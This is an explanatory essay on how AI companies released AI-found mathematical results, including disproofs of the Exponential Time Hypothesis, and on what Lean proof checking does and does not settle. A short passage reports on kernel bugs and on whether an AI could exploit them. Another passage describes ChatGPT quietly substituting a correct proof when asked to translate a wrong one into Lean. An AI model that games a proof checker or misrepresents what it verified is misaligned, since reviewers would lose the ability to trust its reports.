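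The day before the announcement, AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI, had warned against this kind of arrangement. According to IT之家's summary, AGMAI objected that giving selected people early access is unnecessary, borrows their prestige for the company, and risks unequal access, biased selection and needless delay. AGMAI wanted laboratories to post their results on academic preprint servers, with formal proofs and an explanation of how they had chosen the problems. It also wanted them to provide money and practical support for the people who interpret the results.

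After the announcement, AGMAI called on OpenAI to release the physics manuscript and its Lean proof immediately. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had said it was delaying release to finish the formalisation, and now said the formalisation was complete. That removes one reason for waiting, but the shepherds also wanted to write the paper themselves. AGMAI would presumably reply that equal access matters more than who writes the first readable version. AGMAI has the stronger argument here, because the shepherds would lose only their head start if the manuscript were public.

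### The ETH group

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams, who had already refuted a version of ETH. Williams then brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, the two people who had proposed ETH. According to Novaknown, which cites the journal *Science*, the three signed no non-disclosure agreement and took no payment.

These terms protect the group's independence. Without a non-disclosure agreement, its members can publish whatever they find, including anything that embarrasses OpenAI. Without a fee, they have no income to lose by doing so. But the lack of a fee also means that the shepherds, or the universities that employ them, pay for work that OpenAI wanted done.

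They explained their involvement to colleagues in theoretical computer science (TCS) in an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*. They wrote that OpenAI had told them of a "claimed refutation" and that their names might appear in connection with its release, and they invited others to take part. They also opened a public discussion blog on 26 October, with the warning that "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim."

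The warning addressed AGMAI's worry about borrowed prestige, though a disclaimer has limited effect. Two days later, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that OpenAI would partner with "three of my favorite complexity theorists" and that, although he had not verified the proof, it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". He also knew of the Lean proof and Anthropic's paper, so his confidence may not have come from the theorists' involvement. But readers who know nothing about Lean will probably be reassured that the inventors of the hypothesis are involved, whatever the disclaimer says.

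The group may have been most useful before anything became public, because an expert who tells a company early that its paper is incomprehensible saves later readers trouble. According to Novaknown, *Science* reported that OpenAI's first version was unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI's model had made its core discovery on 16 October, so the rewriting took up nearly all the time before the announcement. The shepherds therefore had a head start of at most ten days over their colleagues.

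The group had not produced a report by 28 November or set a date for one. It had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year and was asking the community what form it should take. *Science* reported that a conference might follow, possibly in person in 2027. Volunteers were using the blog to report their own checks of both companies' Lean proofs.

Most of the visible progress in understanding the disproof has come from people outside the group. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days. Szeider released a script that reproduces his size thresholds for OpenAI's algorithms. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with a self-contained, 18-page elementary refutation.

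All of them could work because OpenAI or Anthropic had put the material online. This is fairly strong evidence for AGMAI's view that open release matters more than appointed interpreters, at least for a result as famous as this one. It is weaker evidence that the shepherds were unnecessary. A month is a short time for academics with other duties, and explaining what happens to 800 papers takes longer than simplifying one proof. If the planned meetings help authors repair those papers, the group will have done something the faster volunteers did not attempt.

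### Anthropic's release

Anthropic made no similar arrangement, and Novaknown found that it had appointed no outside reviewers. It put its paper and Lean files in a public repository on 26 October, after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic reported that its model had discovered the algorithm on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's model, using 14 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and "no human input". AI models also wrote the Lean proof, and other copies of the same models reviewed it. Anthropic wrote in the accompanying notes that it had kept the formal statement of the theorem short so that a reader could check it against the paper.

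This approach avoids some of the objections to OpenAI's, because Anthropic gave nobody privileged access and didn't rely on anyone else's reputation. Researchers such as Majdoddin studied and improved its algorithm anyway. But Anthropic left all the explaining to volunteers, and it benefited from the group that OpenAI had recruited, since the discussion blog covers both disproofs.

The near tie between the companies also limits how long shepherds can work in private. If OpenAI had given Williams and his colleagues three months to prepare a clear account, Anthropic could have published long before they finished. A company that waits for its experts risks losing priority, unless the companies agree to wait or care less about being first. OpenAI's refusal of academic credit may slightly weaken the incentive to publish first, but whoever announces first still gets the publicity.

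### Choosing the results and the experts

OpenAI decides which problems its internal models work on, which answers to publish and whom to contact first. Outsiders can't see what else a model has solved, so they have no say in the order of results. Pearl compares OpenAI, if it took the plan to extremes, to the tyrant in *Mad Max: Fury Road* who doles out water to his thirsty subjects.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that choosing the first shepherds "creates asymmetry of information" and affects who becomes involved first. Karch thought it was very bad for OpenAI to pick the experts itself, because the large laboratories already have enough power. He first suggested a selection procedure, then acknowledged that it would probably select leading academics anyway. For ETH, it would be hard to find a procedure that didn't select Impagliazzo and Paturi.

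Selecting experts therefore did little harm in the ETH case, because everyone could read the paper from the first day of the announcement, the experts were obvious candidates, and they could speak freely. In the physics case, however, the selected experts could read the proof before their colleagues and controlled when their colleagues could read it. A physicist outside the group who was working on the same problem could not tell whether to continue. Brendan Hassett of Brown University, arguing for openness more generally, told The Verge that if several teams around the world study the results, the researchers who need the new tools can start using them sooner.

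The choice of problems is harder to correct than the choice of experts. A company has reason to favour famous problems because they attract attention, while researchers in the field might prefer help with an obscure lemma that is blocking ten other projects. AGMAI asks laboratories to explain how they select problems, which would reveal such a bias but not remove it. Researchers would have more influence if they had access to the model and could put their own questions to it.

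### Who pays for the work?

Academics have long done some unpaid work for companies, such as refereeing papers for commercial publishers. They also explain each other's theorems because they want to understand them, and O'Donnell and Kintali didn't need a shepherd or a contract to do this. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, figuring out why a surprising proof works is itself research and can lead to new theorems.

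But refereeing, unlike this arrangement, is reciprocal. The people who review papers also submit them, and over a career the two roughly balance. OpenAI's models can produce papers much faster than any number of volunteers can read them, and OpenAI does not referee anyone's work in return. A researcher who spends a year interpreting AI results also has a year less for original work, which most hiring committees still reward.

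OpenAI has offered some money to the field, though not directly to the academics who interpret its results. It reportedly gave five million dollars to the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds mathematics and basic science, presumably to support the academic side of this work. Unlike direct fees, such a gift can pay people to interpret AI results without OpenAI picking its own examiners, provided the foundation chooses the recipients.

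The gift is at most a third of what Aaronson estimated that OpenAI had spent on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem alone. But at about 100,000 dollars a year, it would pay for 50 years of a postdoctoral researcher's work, several times the seven years that the October collection would take at a week per result. The ETH group has already spent more than a month on a single result, so each one may take much longer than a week. OpenAI also publishes important results every few weeks, and a single gift can't fund the work of understanding them indefinitely.

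### Access to the models

OpenAI's main answer to the charge that it owns the best tools is its programme ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. The programme began three months before the disproof, so OpenAI did not design it in response to complaints about the shepherds. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), published on 29 July, OpenAI promised free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers, and argued that frontier AI ought to benefit more people than "a few companies and well-resourced labs".

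By 10 August, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, which together asked for up to 65,000 places. It planned to fill the first 10,000 places, a small part of the number it had promised, by lottery and to put new applicants on a waiting list.

On 16 November OpenAI doubled its eventual target to 200,000 researchers. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* set out the terms of the next round, which opened a week later with 50,000 new grants. Each grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than Pro, so the round could reach 150,000 people. Participants also receive training. OpenAI does not train its models on data they share through the programme unless they change the default, which matters to anyone who wants to discuss an unpublished idea.

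OpenAI replaced the lottery with a first-come, first-served system. This is simpler to run, but it favours researchers who hear about the round early and have time to apply on the first day. OpenAI did promise to email eligible people on the waiting list before applications opened.

Even a model that anyone can buy is useful for interpreting results. In an AI statement quoted by Cook, Mazor and Pass say they used ChatGPT extensively while working on their elementary refutation. They say that the main ideas were their own and that the model helped them explore definitions and turn sketches into formal proofs. Free access could give that kind of help to researchers who have no grant to pay for it.

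The programme does not give academics the internal models that make the major discoveries. When OpenAI published the October collection, it promised to "responsibly release the model that produced these results", but until it does, outsiders cannot rerun the work or give the model their own problems. They can only interpret what OpenAI chooses to publish, using tools that OpenAI can withdraw. Universities could reduce that dependence by using Anthropic's models or the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though the open ones are some months behind.

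More access would not satisfy everyone. Xiaoyu He, a mathematician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told The Verge that OpenAI was making a show of responsibility while avoiding the central problem, which was that AI was solving fundamental problems quickly, without contributions from human researchers, and producing proofs that were hard to read and check. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who was more resigned, said that someone would be unhappy however OpenAI released its results, and that the task was to find the least contentious way. The shepherds and the free subscriptions deal with what happens after a discovery, but Xiaoyu He's complaint is about the discovery itself. The only proposals that address that complaint directly would change how fast the companies produce results or who takes part in finding them.

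## Should AI companies slow down the release of major results?

Mathematicians were calling for restraint weeks before the disproof of ETH, though they did not all want the same kind. An AI company could stop attempting famous problems, delay publishing what its models find, release results in batches that experts can absorb, or publish only results that someone can explain. A good argument for one of these policies may not support another.

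### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao, one of the 25, explained that they had skipped a wider consultation because the matter was urgent. AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics about a week earlier, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The declaration's argument has four steps.

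1. The main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
2. The proxy used to work, because solving a famous problem took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks.
3. AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, and their models can now solve them without anyone going through that process.
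4. Companies can therefore keep scoring higher while human understanding stands still or even declines.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, rejects the first step. He argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while for others the reverse is true. He agrees that mathematics is in a crisis, but the letter seemed to him to treat his temperament, which many others share, as wrong. This disagreement matters less for policy than it might appear to. Martin Hairer signed the declaration and Gowers did not, yet both advise companies on how to release results, as members of AGMAI.

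The fourth step needs an explanation of how a correct theorem could do damage. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground", meaning the problems on which people develop skills and ideas. Gowers gives a good example of how working on such a problem can help someone. When he was about 11, he tried to prove the case of Fermat's Last Theorem that concerns cubes, and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n, and this helped him understand polynomials better when he met them later.

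Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. Gowers didn't know that, which may have kept him going, but a solved problem can evidently still teach someone a great deal. AI takes away the professional reward for being first, and with it a student's reason to spend years on a problem. This loss is serious, but slower publication would only postpone it, while universities could reduce it by rewarding other kinds of work.

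The medallists wrote that mathematicians, companies and society must address these issues urgently, and they complained of rushed announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They made no specific request of companies and did not ask anyone to stop, wait or publish less. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the text by 22 September (Hairer, 2026, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*), but someone could sign it while favouring any of the four kinds of restraint, or none. The Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians, was slightly more specific. According to a summary by Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science, it calls for commercial uses of AI to meet the standards expected of academic research.

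### The case against doing the work at all

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding a day after the declaration. Its members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-written text. On 7 October, the Association condemned OpenAI's release from the previous day.

In *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics argued that mathematicians have their own view of what counts as progress and "did not ask for this work to be done". It said that OpenAI had cited AGMAI's advice while ignoring AGMAI's instruction that companies not run advanced problems on internal models. It called the publication of over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and concluded that mathematicians should stop working with OpenAI.

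Its account of AGMAI's advice is accurate but incomplete. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, does begin by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, but it then advises any company with significant results to release them "as soon as possible". OpenAI was just as selective. It wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations, but this was true only of how it published the results. On the day of the release, AGMAI said that advising OpenAI did not mean approving of how it had obtained them, as 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公開AI數學證明，AGMAI說明後續評議原則*.

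A boycott would deprive OpenAI of advice, prestige and people to interpret its results, but it would prevent few theorems, because OpenAI's models now need little outside help to find them. It would probably also make the results harder to understand. Hairer admits that companies can "simply ignore" AGMAI, and expects them to use its words for publicity. He joined anyway, because mathematicians who refuse to answer when a company asks how to do better can hardly complain about its behaviour afterwards. Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had wanted to learn them. OpenAI's later conduct partly supports both views, since it consulted specialists before the announcements of 26 October but kept trying its internal models on famous problems.

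Others have chosen cooperation. Thirty-two mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, just before the ETH announcements. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes seven main recommendations. One is to form lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians, and none is for companies to slow down. People from industry helped write the report, so it is weak evidence of what academics would have asked for on their own.

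### Aaronson's reply

Aaronson answered the Association on 9 October in an update to "The Mathocalypse". He called it "totally untenable" to hold that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems and gave three arguments.

He wrote that mathematical problems are there for anyone to try, "even a hated corporation". This is hard to dispute as a rule about who may attempt a problem. But mathematicians also expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, check it and take full responsibility for it, a rule AGMAI describes as one of their most important. A critic can accept that OpenAI was entitled to try the problems and still object to how it published the answers.

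Aaronson also saw no argument that restraint would serve the public, as opposed to "various mathematicians' narrow career interests". The medallists had at least begun to make one by pointing out that science and technology depend on mathematics, which depends on people whose training takes years. Aaronson's own view lends this some support, because he expects the October results to have practical value once human mathematicians understand them. But the need for trained people is a better argument for funding students than for withholding theorems, and nobody has shown that delaying publication would keep students in the field.

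His remaining argument was that nobody could enforce a ban, since anyone with a subscription to GPT or Claude would soon be able to solve such problems. He was proved right within two months, when Khanna, Putterman and Song got the main ideas for their network algorithm from a commercially available model. A government could restrain the few companies with the strongest models, and the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) asked for "democratic oversight" of them. Such a rule would protect a given problem only until publicly available models could solve it.

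Aaronson did write that mathematicians and theorists should hold AI companies' "feet to the fire", above all over the pace of AI development and the prevention of a catastrophe. Slowing the release of theorems is a different aim, and the two can conflict. If a company kept its theorems private but trained models as fast as before, outsiders would know less about what those models can do.

### Altman's case for publishing

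Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the company's pace on the Cheeky Pint podcast. He said that "Humanity deserves fundamental knowledge" and that OpenAI should not be "sitting on a major fundamental science discovery", TechRadar reported on 31 October. He also promised much more to come.

This is a strong argument against keeping a discovery secret for good. It counts against waiting a few weeks only if waiting does harm, and the public would rarely notice a delay that short. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them improves on the standard method for the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly in signal processing. Ignoring hidden constants, it reduces the running time for a billion data points by less than one part in a hundred billion.

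The effort that researchers could waste during a delay is a better reason for prompt release than humanity's claim to the theorem. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September, but the company did not release it until 6 October. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards such a proof for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. In those 13 days, she and others could have kept working on a problem that OpenAI had already solved.

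OpenAI has not followed Altman's principle consistently, since it held back the manuscript of its quantum field theory result. AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further" (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). The principle also applies only to discoveries that a company has already made. It is not a reason to attempt a famous problem, or to publish a manuscript that experts can't read.

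### What the race over ETH shows about restraint

Both companies' models disproved ETH on the same day, so neither company could have prevented the disproof by itself. If OpenAI had never tried the problem, Anthropic would still have had its disproof, and if OpenAI had waited for a full explanation, Anthropic could have published first. But Anthropic published after OpenAI's announcement, so nobody can tell how long it would have waited without a rival.

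AI companies compete for investment as well as scientific priority. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a critic of the industry, said in June that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. An AFP report in The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), adds that Anthropic was then moving towards a stock market listing and that OpenAI seemed close behind. A famous theorem is useful publicity at such a time, but its publicity value may decline. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) argues that solving open problems is a good way to convince people who doubt that AI can do research, but not obviously the best use of AI once they are convinced.

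If a rival has a 2% chance each day of publishing the same result, a company that waits ten days to release it has an 18% chance of losing its lead, and one that waits 90 days has an 84% chance. The 2% is invented, and the true figure must vary a great deal between results. It was evidently high for ETH, and probably for VP ≠ VNP, which both companies also proved. It may be close to zero for an obscure lemma, so a company could easily delay results that few people are waiting for.

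### Leaving the problems alone

If every AI company left famous problems alone, the people who want to solve them would benefit, and so would students who need a first success. But it would hurt those who need the answers. Without the disproof of ETH, everyone whose work relied on the hypothesis would have gone on building on a false assumption. If only one company abstained, a rival would solve the problems instead, so abstention works only if all the leading companies agree to it or the law requires it.

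Under AGMAI's narrower request, a company could try ETH only with models it already sells, so academics could use the same models at the same time. People outside the companies would then make more of the discoveries, and they would choose the problems and could explain the answers. But companies also use hard problems to test what a new model can do before they sell it, and no company is likely to give up that test while its rivals keep it.

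### Delaying publication

OpenAI tried delaying a release in September. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, it announced that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It published the proofs 15 days later. AGMAI used part of that time to survey mathematicians, and more than 600 replied. AGMAI called for release as soon as possible, which it said "a clear plurality" of respondents supported.

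Researchers had good reason to be impatient. After the announcement, they knew that many problems had been solved but not which ones, so anyone with a half-finished proof had to guess whether to continue. A company that needs time would do less harm by saying nothing until it is ready to release its results. Some people would then waste effort without knowing it, as happened with the Unique Games Conjecture, but the whole field would not be left guessing.

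More results also accumulated during the wait. By 6 October the collection contained about 234 full solutions, roughly twice the number announced on 21 September, although OpenAI may have counted differently the first time. The extra time was not enough to find every mistake. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, which had a sign error, according to Signal Desk.

A company can delay a release by several days without losing the race, since OpenAI spent ten days rewriting its ETH paper and still came first. A company could wait longer with less risk if it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the manuscript, which is a short code computed from the file. The code reveals nothing about the contents but lets the company show later that it had the file on that date. This would protect the company's claim to priority, but not its press coverage.

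### Releasing results in batches

According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Tao has warned that a scarcity of proofs could turn into an overload, with results arriving faster than people can review them. Releasing results in smaller batches seems the natural remedy, because each result would get more attention and experts would have time to find the errors in one batch before the next arrived.

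OpenAI would have needed more than ten years to publish the October collection at three results a month, or about nine months at ten a week. In those nine months, its models would have found many more results. Releasing results in batches can spread out a single burst, but if models keep producing results faster than people can study them, the backlog grows without limit. Researchers whose problem is in a late batch also have to wait longer for everyone else's convenience, and the company decides the order.

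The total also exaggerates the burden on any one reader. The collection covers number theory, geometry, analysis, theoretical computer science and other subjects, so a specialist needs to follow only a few of the 372 groups. OpenAI could have published everything at once and asked experts in each field to recommend where to start. That would have given readers most of the benefit of small batches, without the risk that a rival would publish a withheld result first.

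### Publishing only with an explanation

This policy comes closest to what the medallists value, and the delay it would cause depends entirely on what counts as an explanation. A strict rule would require a person to understand the whole proof before the company could publish it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 600 days just to read it. The Association complained that no human being could reasonably claim to understand such a document. Under the strict rule, number theorists would still not have the proof, although many of them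 have theorems that depend on the hypothesis.

Some human proofs would also fail such a strict test. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), cites the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks in the theory of symmetry. Its proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The comparison is imperfect because somebody understood each part of that proof when writing it.

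AGMAI proposes a weaker rule. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody fully understands it, the company should still publish, but only after using its models to search for and cite earlier work, and to rewrite the proof with a friendly introduction and precise statements. The company should also disclose the model, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. AGMAI wants companies to fund interpretation through existing nonprofit institutions, which would decide who gets the money.

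OpenAI's October release shows why AGMAI asked for the rewriting. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and found its citations often irrelevant. A company can fix much of this in a week or two, so a single company could follow AGMAI's rule without being beaten to many results. The stricter rule would also have excluded the volunteers who found simpler disproofs of ETH once the originals were public.

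## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what is left for people to check?

AGMAI's rule lets a company publish a proof that nobody fully understands. That makes sense only if something other than a human reader can show that the proof is correct. For the disproof of ETH, both companies relied on Lean, which gives very strong evidence that a formal theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they care about, and a correct proof may not help them see why the theorem is true.

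### How Lean checks a proof

Lean uses type theory, a system of logic in which every object has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B are both true, then A is true" is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the proof of A. Lean checks this function by working out the type of its output and comparing it with the type the statement requires. A long proof contains a huge number of steps like this.

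Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so a person or an AI model can find it by any method, including guesswork. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures mathematicians who think in sets that they lose nothing by working in Lean's type theory, since results from 1997 show how to translate between set theory and a close relative of that type theory. Proofs can also cite mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

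Two easy ways to cheat in Lean are to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and to add an axiom. For example, a user could add "ETH is false" as an axiom and then disprove ETH in one line. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem. The formal version of *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a result about distances between points in the plane, comes with such a list. It contains only Lean's three standard axioms: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and one can treat related objects as identical.

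A mistake in the kernel is harder to notice. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced this to a programming error, which his team corrected within an hour of the report. An outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the file because of an unrelated error. Soon afterwards a researcher at OpenAI used AI to find several more errors in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

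Lean's developers have responded by encouraging more checkers, and there are now 36. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building one that comes with a proof of its own reliability. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI almost certainly could, but he noted on 20 November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. Once a few independent checkers have accepted a proof, a kernel bug is probably the smallest remaining concern.

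### Reading the statement

Readers can skip the proof of a theorem checked in Lean, but somebody must still read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a statement can go wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean can look right and compile but still be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

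This mistake does no harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is much worse. Suppose someone formalised ETH with a definition of running time that counted each arithmetic operation as one step, however long the numbers. An algorithm could then pack all 2^n assignments into one huge number and test them together in relatively few operations. Lean would accept a proof based on this algorithm, but the proof would not disprove ETH.

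Sometimes the statement is too long to read comfortably. Axiom, an AI company, recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is good evidence for a classification, since a wrong entry in a complete list would probably make the theorem false, but it would be poor evidence for a fast algorithm, because a careless definition of running time can make almost any algorithm fast.

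Statements can also cover less than readers assume. OpenAI's October collection included 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

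### What OpenAI formalised about ETH

OpenAI's ETH paper has a milder version of this problem. Leaving out a polynomial factor, Computational Complexity gives the manuscript's running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The formal theorem has the time

2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n),

times a polynomial in the length of the input. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, takes this bound from OpenAI's scope note, document 378 in its public Lean repository, and Novaknown reports the same difference. The formal bound matches that of the interpolation algorithm in the body of the paper. OpenAI therefore presumably formalised that algorithm and left out the tensor method in the appendix, which gives the better bound.

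Either bound refutes ETH, because its exponent divided by n tends to zero. With t = log n, this ratio is, up to a constant factor, log t / √t for the manuscript and (log t)² / √t for the formal theorem, and √t grows faster than any fixed power of log t.

*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) describes two versions of ETH. The original is false if, for each c > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), ignoring polynomial factors. The algorithm can be different for each c, and there need not be a general method for finding these algorithms. The "uniform" version is false only if a single algorithm solves 3-SAT with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI's theorem gives one algorithm that works for every c, so it refutes both versions. Anyone who reads a formal statement labelled "ETH is false" needs to know which version it negates.

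The bound still disproves ETH with the additional log log n factor, but it is much weaker. Suppose logarithms are base two, the hidden constant is 1, and t = log n. The manuscript's exponent equals n when log t = √t. Both sides are 4 at t = 16, so the exponent stays below n once n exceeds 2^16, or 65,536. For the formal theorem, the condition is (log t)² = √t. Both sides are 256 at t = 65,536, so the exponent stays below n only once n exceeds 2^65,536, or about 10^19,728. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no gain over brute force.

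| Variables (n) | Manuscript's exponent divided by n | Formal theorem's exponent divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 | 4 |
| 2^256 (about 10^77) | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^4,096 (about 10^1,233) | 0.19 | 2.25 |
| 2^65,536 (about 10^19,728) | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2^1,048,576 (about 10^315,653) | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The real constants are not 1, and the thresholds depend heavily on them. If the hidden constant were 100 instead of 1, the manuscript's exponent would fall below n only at about 2^(4.9 million) variables, instead of 2^16. Majdoddin estimates from the constants in OpenAI's text that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, the appendix's method starts to beat the best older algorithms at about 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses.

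### Steps that paper proofs leave out

Both companies' Lean proofs measure time on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, while their papers state times for a model closer to an ordinary computer. Complexity theorists rarely worry about this difference, because an ordinary computer can simulate a Turing machine with little slowdown. A polynomial slowdown could invalidate a claim about n² steps, but it would only change the hidden constant in the exponents of these papers' running times.

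But obvious steps can be tedious to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes formalising a short classical proof about randomised algorithms. Claude could formalise the clever probabilistic part without much trouble. The hard part was a fact so obvious that he had left it out of his own write-up, that a Turing machine can compute a simple combination of bits in polynomial time. He added that OpenAI had just released a Lean proof of a much harder result of this type, and suggested that this might be a reason to disregard his post.

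Volunteers soon dealt with the gap in the ETH proofs. Carlos Toledo pointed it out on the day of the announcements, according to Novaknown, and on 6 November he reported checks that close it for both companies. But his records show that he checked modified copies of the companies' files, that some connecting steps are still in prose, and that Claude agents wrote the bridge between the two models of a computer. He also notes that a person still has to read Lean's definition of ETH and judge whether it agrees with the textbook's. More formalisation can't change that, because the textbook definition is in English.

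At least one complexity researcher, Szeider, soon checked OpenAI's formal statement, concluding on 27 October that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Novaknown's account a month later omits this check. The only reader it names is Totó Busnello, a volunteer who read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

### What Anthropic's disproof adds

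Anthropic also formalised its paper's main theorem in Lean. That theorem has a single log log n factor, so the sharper bound does have a machine-checked proof, though it uses Anthropic's algorithm rather than OpenAI's. But only AI models compared Anthropic's formal statement with its paper, and Anthropic wrote in an appendix that "no person is known to have checked it."

Lean had already checked the steps of the first proof, so a second proof adds little to confidence that they are valid. It does add confidence that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because two companies wrote separate formal definitions of 3-SAT and running time, and a mistake in one would not invalidate the other. But the two efforts were not fully independent. Both used a Turing machine and left the same step informal, so they could also have shared a more serious misunderstanding.

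The best protection against such a misunderstanding is a proof that a person can follow, such as the elementary refutation by Mazor and Pass that Cook describes. Novaknown wrote on the same day as Cook that no person had confirmed either company's proof. Even if nobody ever does, the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer depends on the companies' two papers.

A second method can also give results that the first did not. Majdoddin noticed that Anthropic's algorithm, with a small change, counts how many assignments satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j. On formulas with few clauses per variable, this count takes subexponential time, which refutes a separate hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible. That refutation already followed from either disproof of ETH through an older reduction, but neither company's paper mentions it.

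### Correct theorems with unchecked papers

Lean checks the formal proof, which may differ from the argument in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The wrong proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

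Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, because its proof relies on a different infinite series. A mathematician who borrows the paper's lemma for other work would therefore rely on an estimate that Lean has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong, and the mismatch is no reason to doubt its main theorem.

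They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer can solve. This rules out a method that would faithfully translate every text. A specialist can still compare one paper with its Lean code, and most users of a theorem need only the statement to match.

### Checking without understanding

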